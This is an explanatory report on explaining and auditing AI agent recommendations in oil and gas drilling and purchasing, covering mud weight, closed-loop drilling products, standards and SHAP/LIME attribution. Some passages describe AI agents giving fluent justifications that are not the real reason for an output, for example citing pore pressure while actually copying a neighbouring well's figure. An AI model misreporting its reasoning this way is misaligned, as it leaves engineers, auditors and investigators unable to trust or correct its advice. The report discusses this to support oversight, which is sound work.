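# Explaining and auditing AI recommendations in oil and gas drilling and procurement

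## How AI agents came to advise on drilling and purchasing

Oil and gas companies use software to help decide how to drill wells and what to buy for them. Some of this software gives advice, such as a figure for the density of the drilling fluid, a warning that the pipe may soon jam, or a ranking of suppliers' bids, and some controls the machinery on the rig. Since about 2024, companies have been adding agents, which are AI systems that plan a series of steps, call other software, and recommend or take actions toward a goal. A wrong recommendation can waste days of rig time or, at worst, let oil and gas burst out of the well. Yet the people responsible for the result often cannot follow how the system reached its recommendation. Companies can address this by explaining recommendations or auditing them, which require different information.

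### Drilling a well

A rig turns a bit at the end of a long string of steel pipe. The driller, who sits at the rig's controls, decides how much of the string's weight hangs from the rig's hook and how much rests on the rock. The load on the rock is called the weight on bit. In a vertical hole, if the hook carries 300,000 pounds with the bit off bottom and 280,000 once the bit touches down, the weight on bit is about 20,000 pounds. A gauge near the driller shows both the hook load and the weight on bit, according to the *Glossary of Terms* from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. The rate of penetration is the speed at which the bit deepens the hole, which SLB, an oilfield service company, gives in feet or metres per hour. Pressing harder usually drills faster, until vibration starts to damage the tools.

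Meanwhile, pumps push a dense fluid called drilling mud down the inside of the pipe. Bartlit and colleagues' *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), the US investigation of the Deepwater Horizon disaster, describes how the mud leaves through holes in the bit, cools it, and carries broken rock back up the gap between the pipe and the wall of the well. Equipment on the rig sieves out the rock and pumps the mud down again.

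The mud also holds back the fluids in the rock. How hard it pushes depends on its density, the mud weight, which American crews measure in pounds per gallon. A gallon is 231 cubic inches, so a column of mud one inch square and one foot tall holds 12/231, or about 0.052, of a gallon. The pressure at the foot of a still column, in pounds per square inch, is therefore

pressure = 0.052 × mud weight × vertical depth in feet.

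At 10,000 feet, mud of 12.0 pounds per gallon exerts 6,240 pounds per square inch, and mud of 12.5 exerts 6,500. That pressure has to stay between two limits. The lower limit is the pore pressure, which is the pressure of the fluids inside the rock. If the mud pressure falls below it, fluid flows into the well. This is called a kick, and it can become a blowout if nobody stops it. SLB attributes kicks either to mud that is too light for the rock or to pipe movement that briefly lowers the pressure. The upper limit is the fracture pressure, at which the rock cracks and the mud escapes into it.

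Half a pound per gallon is a large step on this scale. An average kick requires an increase of about that much or less, according to PetroWiki, the Society of Petroleum Engineers' reference site. Speed also matters, because gas expands as it rises. Bartlit and colleagues calculate that ten barrels of gas at 5,000 feet could become more than a thousand at the surface. Both limits also change with depth. When mud heavy enough for the bottom of the hole would crack the rock higher up, the crew stops drilling, lowers a steel lining (casing) into the hole and cements it in place before continuing.

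Heavier mud can also make the pipe stick. When the pressure in the well greatly exceeds the pressure in the rock, the difference pushes the pipe against the wall and can hold it there. SLB's *wall sticking* entry ranks this as the greatest drilling problem worldwide, in time and money, for most drilling organizations. PetroWiki estimates that stuck pipe of all kinds can account for nearly half of a well's total cost. The same half pound that prevents a kick in one layer of rock may jam the pipe in another, so any recommendation to change the mud weight involves a trade-off between the two risks.

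The hours a rig loses to such trouble are called non-productive time, and they are expensive. BP's contract for the Deepwater Horizon set a rate of $533,495 a day, and fuel, supplies and services brought the total daily cost to about $1 million.

### Who does the work

The oil company responsible for a well is called its operator, although its own staff may do little of the physical work. BP was the operator of Macondo, the well in the Gulf of Mexico that blew out on April 20, 2010, killing 11 people. According to the *Chief Counsel's Report*, only seven of the 126 people aboard the rig that day worked for BP. BP's onshore engineers had designed the well, and two BP well site leaders supervised from the rig in shifts. Transocean, the drilling contractor, owned the rig and employed 79 of those aboard, including the drillers. Service companies did the specialized jobs. Halliburton designed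 and pumped the cement, its subsidiary Sperry Drilling collected the sensor data and watched for kicks, and M-I SWACO ran the mud system. Suppliers made the hardware, including Cameron's blowout preventer, the stack of valves on the seabed meant to close the well in an emergency.

The pattern has lasted, and in November 2026 SLB (2026) announced that the Norwegian operator Vår Energi had chosen it as main supplier of drilling services on two contracted rigs, initially for four years. This arrangement involves purchasing throughout, since the operator hires the rig by the day, contracts for mud and cement, and buys pipe and valves that may stay in the ground for decades.

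Dividing the work among several companies makes it awkward to account for a recommendation later. One company may own the sensors, another the model that processes their data, and a third the rig used to carry out the advice, while the operator remains responsible for the well.

### Four kinds of system

People in the industry use "AI" for software that works in quite different ways. Fixed-rule automation follows instructions that engineers wrote in advance, such as stopping a pump when pressure passes a limit. Novos, which runs repetitive drilling steps for the driller, is largely this kind of software. Given the same input, fixed-rule software always takes the same steps and produces the same output, so anyone who has the rules can retrace those steps.

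A physics model uses equations to calculate how the well should behave. The pressure formula above is about the simplest example. Models used in practice also account for the friction of moving mud, temperature and the load of broken rock. When a physics model is wrong, either a measurement was wrong or the equations left something out, and an engineer can check for both.

Machine-learning predictors fit patterns in records of past wells, instead of using such equations, and apply those patterns to the current well. Drilling companies widely adopted them over the past decade to predict equipment failure and choose drilling settings, according to Whitfield's *Generative and agentic AI solutions unlock new insights for drilling*. A predictor might put the chance of stuck pipe in the next hour at 80 percent. The reliability of that estimate depends on how closely the current well resembles the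 past ones.

A language-model agent is built on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. The agent can read reports on wells, break a question into steps, query a database, run engineering software and write a recommendation. According to Whitfield, companies first used language models to search and summarize documents and are now moving to agents that also recommend next steps.

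Real products combine fixed rules with statistical models. Kwantis, a drilling-data company, sells reporting software in which a fixed algorithm divides the sensor record into activities. A language model then gives each activity a standard industry code, based on codes that people assigned to similar operations in the past, and adds a written justification. A single line of the report may therefore contain a time stamp set by a rule and a label that is a statistical guess, so evidence that the time stamp is reliable doesn't show that the label is.

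Any of the four kinds of system could operate at any level of autonomy. At the lowest level, the system gives advice, and a person decides and acts. At a higher level, it prepares an action and carries it out once a person approves. In closed-loop control, the software reads the sensors and sends commands to the equipment without waiting for approval, although the driller watches and can intervene. In drilling, however, the published closed-loop systems rely heavily on physics models, and language-model agents mostly advise.

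### From office software to the rig

AI agents entered the oil and gas industry through office software. The Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC) gave its whole staff Microsoft's Copilot assistant in November 2023, according to The National's *Adnoc signs Microsoft deal to co-develop and deploy AI agents* (2025). A year later, many of the largest oil companies had adopted similar tools and were trying to extend them to operations, as JPT's *In Abu Dhabi the oil and gas industry gets a glimpse* reported from the industry's annual conference there. ADNOC and AIQ, an Abu Dhabi technology company, then ran a 90-day trial of ENERGYai, a set of agents for studying underground rock. Rigzone's *ADNOC, AIQ Complete Trial Phase of Agentic AI Solution* reports ADNOC's claim that accuracy improved by 70 percent in parts of seismic interpretation, but the figure is hard to interpret without a definition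 of accuracy. A $340 million contract followed in 2025, and Drilling Contractor's *AIQ to deploy agentic AI across ADNOC operations* describes a first working version with five agents, all for subsurface tasks. According to a survey by ADNOC and Microsoft, which both have an interest in a high figure, one energy company in five was using agents to automate complex decisions by late 2025.

ADNOC's newest agreement, signed on November 2, 2026, makes it the first energy company to deploy Frontier, OpenAI's platform for coordinating agents. According to Gulf News, ADNOC will use the agents to plan whole fields by combining underground, engineering and economic studies that teams now carry out one after another. It will also use them to estimate the value of oil still in the ground by forecasting supply, demand, prices and margins. ADNOC expects to prepare complex plans in hours instead of months,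 but the deployment has no published results yet. Nothing in the announcement gives Frontier control of a rig. Asianet Newsable's *ADNOC Becomes World First Energy Firm to Deploy OpenAI Frontier Tech* quotes ADNOC as saying that its experts "will retain oversight of consequential decisions." How much they oversee will depend on which decisions ADNOC counts as consequential. Agents are also used in purchasing, where they compare offers and prepare orders.

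ADNOC's Real-Time Operations Center advises drilling engineers through dashboards and early warnings, using live data from more than 120 rigs in one system built on SLB's software. ADNOC (2026) says that the center cuts engineering effort by 30 to 40 percent, lets engineers support two to three times more rigs, shortens the response to incidents by 4 to 12 hours and helps avoid one to two days of rig downtime. ADNOC published no method for these figures, and SLB (2026) attributes them to ADNOC in its own announcement. The first two figures are also hard to reconcile. Cutting the effort per rig by 30 to 40 percent would let the same engineers cover about 1.4 to 1.7 times as many rigs. To cover two to three times as many, they would have to give each rig less attention, unless the two figures measure different things. The difference matters for oversight because these engineers are supposed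 to notice when a warning is wrong.

Baker Hughes, another large service company, launched Kantori in January, describing it as a combination of AI and physics models that needs "limited human intervention" (Baker Hughes, 2026). The crew can carry out Kantori's recommendations by hand, or the operator can choose to let the software steer the drilling assembly itself (Whitfield, *Intelligent, scalable digital service puts industry closer to autonomous well construction*). Matthias Gatzen, who runs the company's digital business, told Whitfield that the physics models keep the AI's output physically realistic.

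Kantori's trial results compare later wells with earlier ones. In the Middle East, the third well on a site was drilled 24 percent faster in one section and 49 percent faster in another after Baker Hughes brought in Kantori. In Australia, a second well was drilled 40 percent faster on average than the first. But both wells also used a Baker Hughes steering tool alongside Kantori, and crews learn from each well they drill in the same rock. Shell, for example, cut its development cost per barrel in the deepwater Gulf of Mexico by nearly two-thirds from the 1990s onward by repeating what had worked. The largest gain, 84 percent, was off Argentina, between the first and third wells of a campaign that used Kantori throughout, so the software's contribution can't be separated from the crew's growing experience. Gatzen himself mentions that users adapt to the system and get comfortable with it over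 time.

Halliburton's systems control drilling directly. In a well for the Norwegian operator Equinor, announced in 2025, its software used real-time models of the rock, mud and pressure to steer the bit and run the rig's equipment after "the single push of a button." A well off Guyana followed in March 2026. Halliburton says its system there steered within the oil-bearing layer and optimized both drilling and tripping, which means pulling the pipe out of the hole and running it back in.

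In a well drilled for the Italian company Eni off Indonesia, announced in July 2026, Halliburton added managed pressure drilling, which adjusts the pressure in the well from the surface without waiting for a change of mud. The software now coordinated steering, rig machinery and pressure in one loop, in a well with a narrow gap between pore and fracture pressure. Halliburton (2026) reports that efficiency rose by more than 15 percent and that the well stayed under control, but gives no baseline for the 15 percent. The company's headline calls the well an industry first, while its text claims a first for Asia Pacific. The trade magazine account, World Oil's *Halliburton, Eni achieve industry-first closed-loop rig automation in deepwater Indonesia* (2026), attributes both claims to the company.

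There is reasonable evidence that closed-loop drilling works on real wells, but much weaker evidence of how much better it works than a good crew. AI systems are also moving from advising toward acting. Halliburton says its customers are asking for automation that goes beyond decision support, and SLB presents ADNOC's dashboards as a step toward more autonomous operations.

### Why the output is hard to follow

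A model is opaque when its users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. The best-known reason is complexity. ENERGYai includes a language model with 70 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Reading them would not show an engineer why the system preferred one drilling location, because no single parameter represents pore pressure or cost. Machine-learning predictors are far smaller, but many are also hard to follow.

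Secrecy can make even a simple model opaque. A vendor may keep its equations and settings private, so that the operator sees a recommended pump rate but not how the model calculated it. This secrecy is more sensitive when the model's owner also sells drilling services. The Norwegian company Sekal used to sell its drilling software to operators regardless of which service company they hired, and crews have used it on more than 1,300 wells, as JPT's *Halliburton acquires Sekal to expand drilling automation portfolio* reports. Halliburton, which sells drilling services, now owns the model that helps decide how to drill. Agents involve more owners. AIQ, for example, built ENERGYai with G42 and Microsoft, using OpenAI's models among others. A contract or a court order can overcome secrecy, but an operator with full access to a large model may still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer,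 because the model is so complex.

Language models readily generate reasons for their outputs, which creates a problem that older software did not have. When Kwantis's software labels an hour of rig time and adds a justification, the justification reads like an account of how the model chose the label. But the model generated it the same way it generates any other text, so it may be plausible without being the actual reason. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually determined the output, and fluent wording is not evidence of faithfulness. Viswanath Avasarala, founder of the software company DeepIQ, warned in Whitfield's article that a system's answer about how to drill a formation can look impressive and still have very low accuracy if deep domain expertise is missing. Dennis Jol, AIQ's chief executive, said in Qazinform's *Months of oilfield work in 45 minutes?* that a hallucination,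 a confident false statement by a model, "could be catastrophic" in industrial work, and that AIQ therefore always keeps humans in the loop. Human review protects the well only if the reviewers know enough to catch mistakes in well-written text.

### Explaining and auditing

Suppose an agent recommends raising the mud weight from 12.0 to 12.5 pounds per gallon. It might explain to the drilling engineer that it chose 12.5 over 12.0 because gas in the returning mud has doubled and the estimated pore pressure at the bit now corresponds to 12.2. The engineer can immediately check the gas reading or ask whether something else could have caused the increase.

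An audit checks a recommendation against criteria set beforehand, and someone other than the system's maker carries it out. An auditor might ask whether the new mud weight stayed below the fracture pressure of the weakest exposed rock, whether the software used the latest pressure test, and whether someone with the authority to approve the change did so before the crew made it. An auditor with good records can answer all of these questions without examining the model's internals. A recommendation can fail the audit even if its explanation is perfectly faithful, for example when the explanation shows that the agent relied on a pressure test from the wrong well.

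*Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, 2012) reports that many operators audit the safety of their contractors and service companies. It attributes offshore accidents to safety management systems that were incomplete or not carried out diligently. An operator that takes advice from a contractor's software has to extend those audits to the software, its data and the people who approve its recommendations.

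## What drillers, engineers, buyers and investigators need to know

Suppose again that an agent recommends raising the mud weight from 12.0 to 12.5 pounds per gallon. The driller, the drilling engineer and a manager each have to respond. An internal auditor may review the recommendation months later, and an accident investigator will if the well blows out. These people have different decisions to make and very different amounts of time, so an explanation that is enough for one can be useless to another.

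### From the rig floor to the investigation

The driller must decide at once whether to keep drilling, stop and check for flow, or close the well. Making the mud heavier takes hours, because the crew has to mix a heavy mineral powder into it and pump it around the well. The driller therefore needs to know whether fluid is entering the well now, and what to do until the heavier mud arrives. One line on the screen can be enough: "Gas in the returning mud has doubled, so stop and check for flow." As the heavier mud goes down, the driller also needs to know which sign would mean the change was a mistake. If less mud comes back than the pumps send down, the rock may be cracking.

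The drilling engineer has a few hours and can ask why the agent chose 12.5 rather than 12.0 or a smaller increase such as 12.3. Suppose the agent answers, as before, that gas has doubled and that the estimated pore pressure now corresponds to 12.2. The engineer needs to know how the software arrived at 12.2 and how far off it could be. If the true figure is 12.6, mud of 12.5 is still too light. If it is 11.8, the old mud was heavy enough, and the increase only makes the pipe more likely to stick. The gas may also have another cause, because the bit releases gas whenever it grinds up gas-bearing rock, and faster drilling releases more. A calculation can answer part of this without access to the model.

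The manager who approves the change relies on the engineer for the numbers. The manager has to weigh the risk on each side, the alternatives (such as stopping to run casing early) and how to recover if the change goes wrong. JPT's *Beyond Automation*, an article for young engineers that is otherwise enthusiastic about agents, keeps engineers responsible for decisions that affect well integrity and calls for a clear boundary between the agent's analysis and human judgment. To approve the change responsibly, the manager needs to know which parts of the recommendation a person has checked.

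An internal auditor may check a hundred such changes together against the company's rules, and can see patterns that nobody working on a single well could, such as engineers who have never refused the agent's advice. JPT warns that an agent without an auditable decision trail will not meet the industry's standards.

The investigator works backwards from the accident to establish what data the agent had, what the screen showed and when, and whether the well would have blown out anyway. The investigator needs the explanation the crew saw at the time, since a language model may give a different one if asked again. Interviews are a poor substitute. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research on how people explain their own judgments and concluded that those explanations are largely unreliable.

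Buying casing raises similar questions over a longer period. If an agent recommends one supplier's pipe over another's, the buyer has days or weeks to ask where the winning bid was better and what would have made the other bid win. The engineer asks whether the pipe can withstand the pressures in this well. The manager asks how much the ranking depends on the weight the company gave to price, quality and delivery. An auditor checks whether the agent applied the same criteria to every bidder. If the casing leaks decades later, an investigator may want to know which test certificate the agent read.

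### Why this rather than that

Drillers, engineers, buyers and investigators all compare the recommendation with something else. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology, on how people explain things to each other. According to Miller, people ask why something happened instead of an alternative they had in mind, called the foil.

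Miller imagines a program that identifies arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) in pictures. When a user asks why it labelled a picture a spider instead of a beetle, the program answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. It doesn't need to mention the eyes or wings. The user then points out that an octopus can have eight legs too. Leg count doesn't distinguish a spider from an octopus, so the right answer is that the program only classifies arthropods. The picture and the label are the same, but the new foil, an octopus instead of a beetle, requires information about the program's limits.

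In the mud-weight example, the driller compares the recommended 12.5 with carrying on drilling. The engineer may compare it with 12.3, and the manager may compare it with running casing now. The auditor compares the decision with the written procedure, and the investigator compares it with what a careful crew would have done. An agent that explains only why 12.5 is a good mud weight may not address any of these comparisons.

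Contrastive questions are practical because, as *Explainable AI* (2017) points out, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, you can answer one by understanding the difference between two cases, without knowing every cause of either. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that another philosopher, David-Hillel Ruben, doubts that all causal explanation is contrastive, and thinks older theories could account for it even if it were. That dispute matters little to an engineer who is actually choosing between two mud weights.

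More seriously, a contrastive answer leaves out whatever the two options share. If the agent has the wrong depth for the well, it will use that depth to judge both 12.0 and 12.5, so the depth may never come up in an answer about the difference between them. Auditors and investigators therefore need the shared assumptions written down as well.

Miller also found that people explain an event by selecting one or two of its many causes, and that causes explain better than probabilities. "Rock cuttings are building up around the pipe" is a better explanation than "the chance of stuck pipe is 80 percent." But the engineer still needs the 80 percent to decide how much rig time to spend on prevention. Most of Miller's material concerns everyday explanation, so it is a better guide to how people ask questions than to what keeps a well safe.

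Miller's later paper, *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), proposes that systems help people weigh the evidence for and against several options, instead of giving them one recommendation to accept or reject. The agent would set out the case for and against 12.0, 12.3 and 12.5. In experiments reported in *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), this approach improved decisions and reduced reliance on the system, though people also rejected good advice slightly more often. It seems better suited to the engineer, who has a few hours to decide, than to the driller, who has a few seconds.

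### Four kinds of explanation

An explanation of a single output, such as "Gas has doubled and the estimated pore pressure corresponds to 12.2", covers one recommendation on one well. It has to arrive before the decision is made, and it may not hold for the next well.

An explanation of a model's general behaviour describes how the model usually gets from inputs to outputs. For example, the agent might tend to recommend heavier mud when the estimated pore pressure comes within 0.2 pounds per gallon of the current mud weight. Such an explanation helps a manager decide whether to adopt the software, and crews can learn it in training. It can mislead in an unusual well, because it is often only an approximation of a complex model.

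People also need to know a model's limits and its uncertainty. Phillips and colleagues use the example of a program that identifies birds. A picture of an apple is outside its domain, while a blurred picture of a bird is within its domain but too poor for a confident answer. On a rig, the first problem might be a rock formation that none of the training wells passed through, and the second might be a noisy gas sensor. The engineer should respond differently to the two, since a better sensor reading solves only the second.

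A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs, ideally the smallest possible, that would have changed the recommendation. It might tell the engineer that the agent would have stayed at 12.0 if gas had risen by only a quarter. Such explanations can protect a vendor's secrets because they need not reveal how the model works. But several very different counterfactuals can be true of the same recommendation, so whoever picks one can steer the engineer's attention. Counterfactuals also describe the model rather than the well. For example, correcting a faulty gas sensor might reverse the recommendation without changing the pressure in the rock.

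### What NIST and ISO/IEC ask of an explanation

Phillips and colleagues wrote their report for NIST, the US standards agency, and it proposes four principles for any AI system that is supposed to be explainable:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the people who receive the explanation can understand it.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
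- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The third principle is the same as faithfulness, and it is separate from whether the recommendation is right. For example, an agent could recommend the correct mud weight but give a false reason for it.

The principles can also conflict. A full account of a model may be accurate but unreadable. Phillips and colleagues accept that a short explanation is sometimes best, and give the example of a tornado warning, in which forecasters tell people to act without saying how they detected the tornado. A driller facing a possible kick is in much the same position.

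In 2021, NIST knew of no system that could explain itself in a two-way conversation. Language-model agents now can, so an engineer can ask about the 12.3 figure. This makes explanations more meaningful but not, by itself, more accurate. NIST's principles also leave open how to measure success, and its report found little work on testing whether systems recognize their own limits.

ISO/IEC (2025) published the current international guidance, technical specification TS 6254, in September 2025. The specification defines explainability as a property that enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. By that definition, the same software can be explainable to an engineer but not to a driller. The specification treats users, auditors and regulators as separate groups with their own objectives. It describes methods for meeting those objectives but does not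 set a pass mark.

An earlier draft by ISO/IEC (2025), circulated in March, distinguishes a rationale from a justification. A rationale identifies what actually affected a decision. A justification gives information that would be sufficient for the decision, whether or not the system used it. The draft counts both as explanations. Suppose the agent took 12.5 from an old report on a neighbouring well, then justified it on the grounds that 12.5 is safely above the estimated pore pressure of 12.2. The justification may be sound, and an engineer who checks it against the well can act on it. But an investigator who wants to know why the agent chose 12.5, or whether it will make the same kind of choice again, needs the rationale.

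### What DNV found for the Norwegian regulator

Neither of those documents is about oil and gas. *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2024) reviews the risks of AI in the petroleum industry. Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues at DNV, a risk-management company, wrote it for Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, drawing on published research, standards and existing practice.

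"Explainability" here means information about the basis of a system's output. People mostly use it afterward, to learn how the system works and when it fails. "Transparency" means showing, in real time, what the system is doing and what it is set to do next. A driller whose rig runs on automated drilling control mainly needs transparency during the job and explainability in training beforehand.

When people must decide quickly, the review also suggests showing a few essential measurements, using visual or audio cues and describing the proposed action concisely. When they have more time, they can take in more information and consider alternatives. In either case, the system should warn them if a fault may have made its information wrong.

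The review's most important conclusion for drilling is that deep insight into the process is usually far more valuable than insight into the AI. Software can fail without raising an alarm, for instance in a situation it was not trained for, and someone then has to notice the danger from information that does not depend on that software. The agent's explanation does not help, because it comes from the same system and often relies on the same sensors. A faulty gas sensor can produce both a wrong recommendation and an explanation that agrees with it.

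Knowing the well is not a complete defence. Markussen and colleagues note that small deviations are hard to spot, which is a problem when the safety margin is also small. In some wells, half a pound per gallon is most of the margin. The readings on the driller's screen may also have the same fault as the data fed to the model. For these reasons, the review urges the industry to explore automatic detection that works independently of the AI.

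The review's worked example is predictive maintenance on an offshore drilling platform. Sensors record vibration, temperature and pressure in critical equipment. A machine-learning model compares the readings with past failures and maintenance reports, predicts the next failure and suggests when to service the equipment. The example lists fewer accidents, less downtime and lower costs as expected benefits, but it describes no actual platform and gives no results. The challenges listed include false alarms and missed failures, cybersecurity, staff training and compliance with safety standards. The list omits explainability, even though the review warns elsewhere that such systems could lead companies to service equipment too rarely. A maintenance engineer who is advised to postpone an inspection has good reason to ask why, and has time to do so.

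### Would proven reliability be enough?

People rely on plenty of equipment they cannot explain. The case for valuing reliability over explanation is strong for a driller's kick alarm, because the driller's safety depends on acting within seconds.

Even so, the driller needs separate rates for missed kicks and false alarms, measured on similar wells, rather than one accuracy figure. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work for Havtil, write that many models may show 70, 80 or 90 percent accuracy in testing. If an alarm is right 90 percent of the time, both when a kick is starting and when it isn't, and a kick starts in one hour out of 100, then in 1,000 hours the alarm catches 9 of the 10 kicks but also sounds in 99 of the 990 quiet hours. Only 9 of its 108 alarms, or one in 12, are real. Kicks are much rarer in practice, so the share of real alarms is even lower.

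Recommendations are harder to score than alarms. If the crew raises the mud weight and no kick follows, nobody knows whether one would have come if the weight had stayed at 12.0. The engineer also can't tell from the agent's good record on other wells whether it has the right data for this one.

A good record can't prove that software is safe, either. Markussen and colleagues explain that software can receive too many combinations of inputs to test them all, and that a program may run for years before it receives one that makes it fail. They know of no agreed way to calculate the probability of such a failure. Under the safety standards they cite, companies must assume that ordinary control software in a safety-critical process will have a dangerous undetected fault more often than once every 10 years. The same standards recommend assuming that a safeguard which depends on human action reduces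 the risk by a factor of 10 at most, so a well-informed driller is no substitute for an independent safety system.

The record may also come from a different version of the software. Lootz and colleagues have seen suppliers change a system without telling buyers, or fail to document the model version and the data it uses. Havtil has received no reports of AI incidents, but the industry has no criteria for reporting them, so the absence of reports is weak evidence of safety.

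Reliability figures are most useful to a manager deciding whether to adopt a system, and to an auditor checking whether it performs as promised. They don't show the auditor whether the right person approved a particular change. A buyer can check an agent's delivery forecasts against the actual dates, but can't test its choice of "best" bid the same way, because that choice depends on how much the company cares about price, quality and speed. A system that is right 99 percent of the time may still have caused the accident, so its record mainly helps an investigator judge whether the crew was reasonable to trust it.

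The times in this table are rough, and a well that is already flowing shortens the first three.

| Role | Time available | Question | Sufficient evidence | What would make the explanation fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driller | Seconds to minutes | Is the well flowing, and what do I do now? | A clear action, the one or two readings behind it, and a check that does not depend on the agent | It is too long, arrives too late or relies on a faulty sensor |
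| Drilling engineer | Hours | Why 12.5 rather than 12.0 or 12.3? | Source data, the range of uncertainty, other possible causes of the gas, and limits for all the exposed rock | It compares the wrong options or hides a shared assumption |
| Approving manager | Minutes to hours | Which risk are we accepting, and who has checked it? | The engineer's review, the alternatives, a way back, and proof that the software suits this well | It presents one option as the only one or hides what nobody checked |
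| Casing buyer | Days to weeks | Why this supplier rather than that one? | Both bids scored on the same criteria, the weights, and what would reverse the ranking | It gives good reasons that played no part in the ranking |
| Internal auditor | Weeks to months | Did the system and the people follow the rules? | Versions, inputs, approvals and refusals across many decisions | It covers one decision well but leaves no record of the others |
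| Accident investigator | Months to years | What did the agent and the crew know, and when? | Original time-stamped data, screens, messages and actions, with the software version | Someone generated it after the accident, or the company overwrote the records |

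## Explaining a prediction by the inputs behind it

If a model predicts a 70 percent chance of stuck pipe, the drilling engineer will want to know which readings raised it. Feature attribution, the usual tool for this, divides a model's output among its inputs. Torque, the twisting force on the pipe, might account for one part of the risk and mud flow for another. Attribution suits machine-learning models that use a fixed list of measurements, as those predicting stuck pipe, kicks and rate of penetration usually do. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) identifies SHAP and LIME, both forms of attribution, as the most widely used explanation methods.

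### Dividing a prediction between torque and flow

SHAP builds on Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide a team's winnings among players who contributed different amounts. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

Suppose a model predicts stuck pipe using only torque and flow. Its predicted risk is 0.10 with neither reading known, 0.30 with torque alone, 0.20 with flow alone, and 0.70 with both. How much torque adds to the predicted risk depends on whether flow is already known, so torque's Shapley value averages the increase over both orders in which the readings can be added.

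| Order | Torque adds | Flow adds |
|---|---|---|
| Torque first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 |
| Flow first | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Torque therefore receives 0.35 and flow 0.25. These add up to 0.60, the difference between the prediction of 0.70 and the starting point of 0.10.

With more inputs, the calculation averages over every possible order. The share of input i is

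φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the prediction when the model knows only those inputs. The second bracket is what input i adds to the set. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, that fraction is always one half, so torque receives ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.35, as in the table.

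Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets four fairness conditions. The shares must add up to the total, an input that never changes the prediction must get nothing, and two interchangeable inputs must get the same amount. If two models' predictions are added together, each input's share must be the sum of its shares in the two models. This proof is a large part of SHAP's appeal. But the conditions define a fair way to divide winnings, which may not be what an engineer needs when trying to free a stuck pipe.

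Most models can't run with a reading missing, so the software has to substitute a value. *Modelling the dielectric constants of crystals using machine learning* (2020), a materials study, used the missing input's median. More often, SHAP software tries many values from a set of past cases, called the background data, and averages the resulting predictions. The explanation depends on which cases are used. If every well in the background data had high torque, high torque on the current well will receive little credit. To find out why the risk is higher than it was an hour ago, an engineer needs background data from an hour ago rather than an average of the whole field.

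### What the 0.35 leaves out

The 0.25 attributed to flow can differ from the amount by which the predicted risk would fall if flow returned to normal. In the example, if the software replaces an unknown reading with its typical value, returning flow to that value would cut the predicted risk from 0.70 to 0.30, a fall of 0.40.

The difference arises because torque and flow have a joint effect. Separately they add 0.20 and 0.10, but together they add 0.60, and the Shapley formula splits the extra 0.30 equally between them. A model with no joint effect that predicted 0.45 from torque alone, 0.35 from flow alone and 0.70 from both would produce the same shares of 0.35 and 0.25. Later versions of SHAP can report the joint effect separately, which here would give 0.20 for torque, 0.10 for flow and 0.30 for the combination. With 18 inputs, however, there are 153 pairs to look at.

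An input's share of the prediction also doesn't show that the input causes stuck pipe. Torque often rises because rock cuttings have already built up around the pipe. The crew could lower torque by turning the pipe more slowly, and the model's predicted risk would fall. But rotation helps stir the cuttings back into the mud, so the real risk might go up. The attribution correctly describes how the model responds to torque, but it would still lead the crew to the wrong action.

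SLB's *From ML to explainable ML* (2021) describes a model that SLB trained on some 15,000 runs of a drilling tool to predict mechanical events. For one category, with more than 3,000 events, SHAP ranked mud density as the most important input, followed by the pressure and maximum temperature in the well. Based on this ranking, SLB sent its crews new recommendations for configuring the tool in heavy mud. Heavy mud usually goes with deep, hot, high-pressure wells, so the ranking can't separate the effect of density from the effects of heat and pressure. The recommendations may still be useful, since they apply where the events happen, whatever the cause. But the ranking would be less useful to a crew that tried to prevent the events by thinning the mud, because density may not be the cause.

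### How the software gets its numbers

The number of possible sets doubles with each added input, from four with two inputs to 262,144 with 18, and the software may need hundreds of predictions for each set. SHAP therefore usually approximates the Shapley values. KernelSHAP, its general-purpose version, takes a sample of the sets, runs the model with only the inputs in each set known, and fits a simple formula to the results. *Quantifying and Explaining Machine Learning Uncertainty in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2023) gives the formula as a starting value plus one contribution for each input that is present. KernelSHAP weights the sets so that, if it used all of them, the contributions would equal the Shapley values.

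A faster algorithm can calculate the values exactly for models built from decision trees. Magzoub, Al Mansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting rate of penetration (ROP) with machine learning models*, used exact values for two tree-based models and approximate values for a third model that predicts from the most similar past readings. The arithmetic behind exact values is complete, but the values still depend on how the software fills in missing inputs.

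LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the current readings, runs the model on each, and fits a straight-line formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the current readings. The formula might show the predicted risk rising by 0.04 for every extra 1,000 foot-pounds of torque. This is a slope, whereas a Shapley value is a share of the difference between the prediction and a baseline, so the two can differ even when both are correct.

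LIME's explanation also depends on how much the altered copies differ from the original input. Suppose the predicted risk is flat up to a certain torque and then jumps, and the current reading is just below the jump. Torque appears to have no effect if the copies change it only very slightly, but a strong effect if the changes are large enough to cross the jump. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* adds that LIME is faster than SHAP but explains only one prediction at a time, while SHAP can also summarize a whole dataset.

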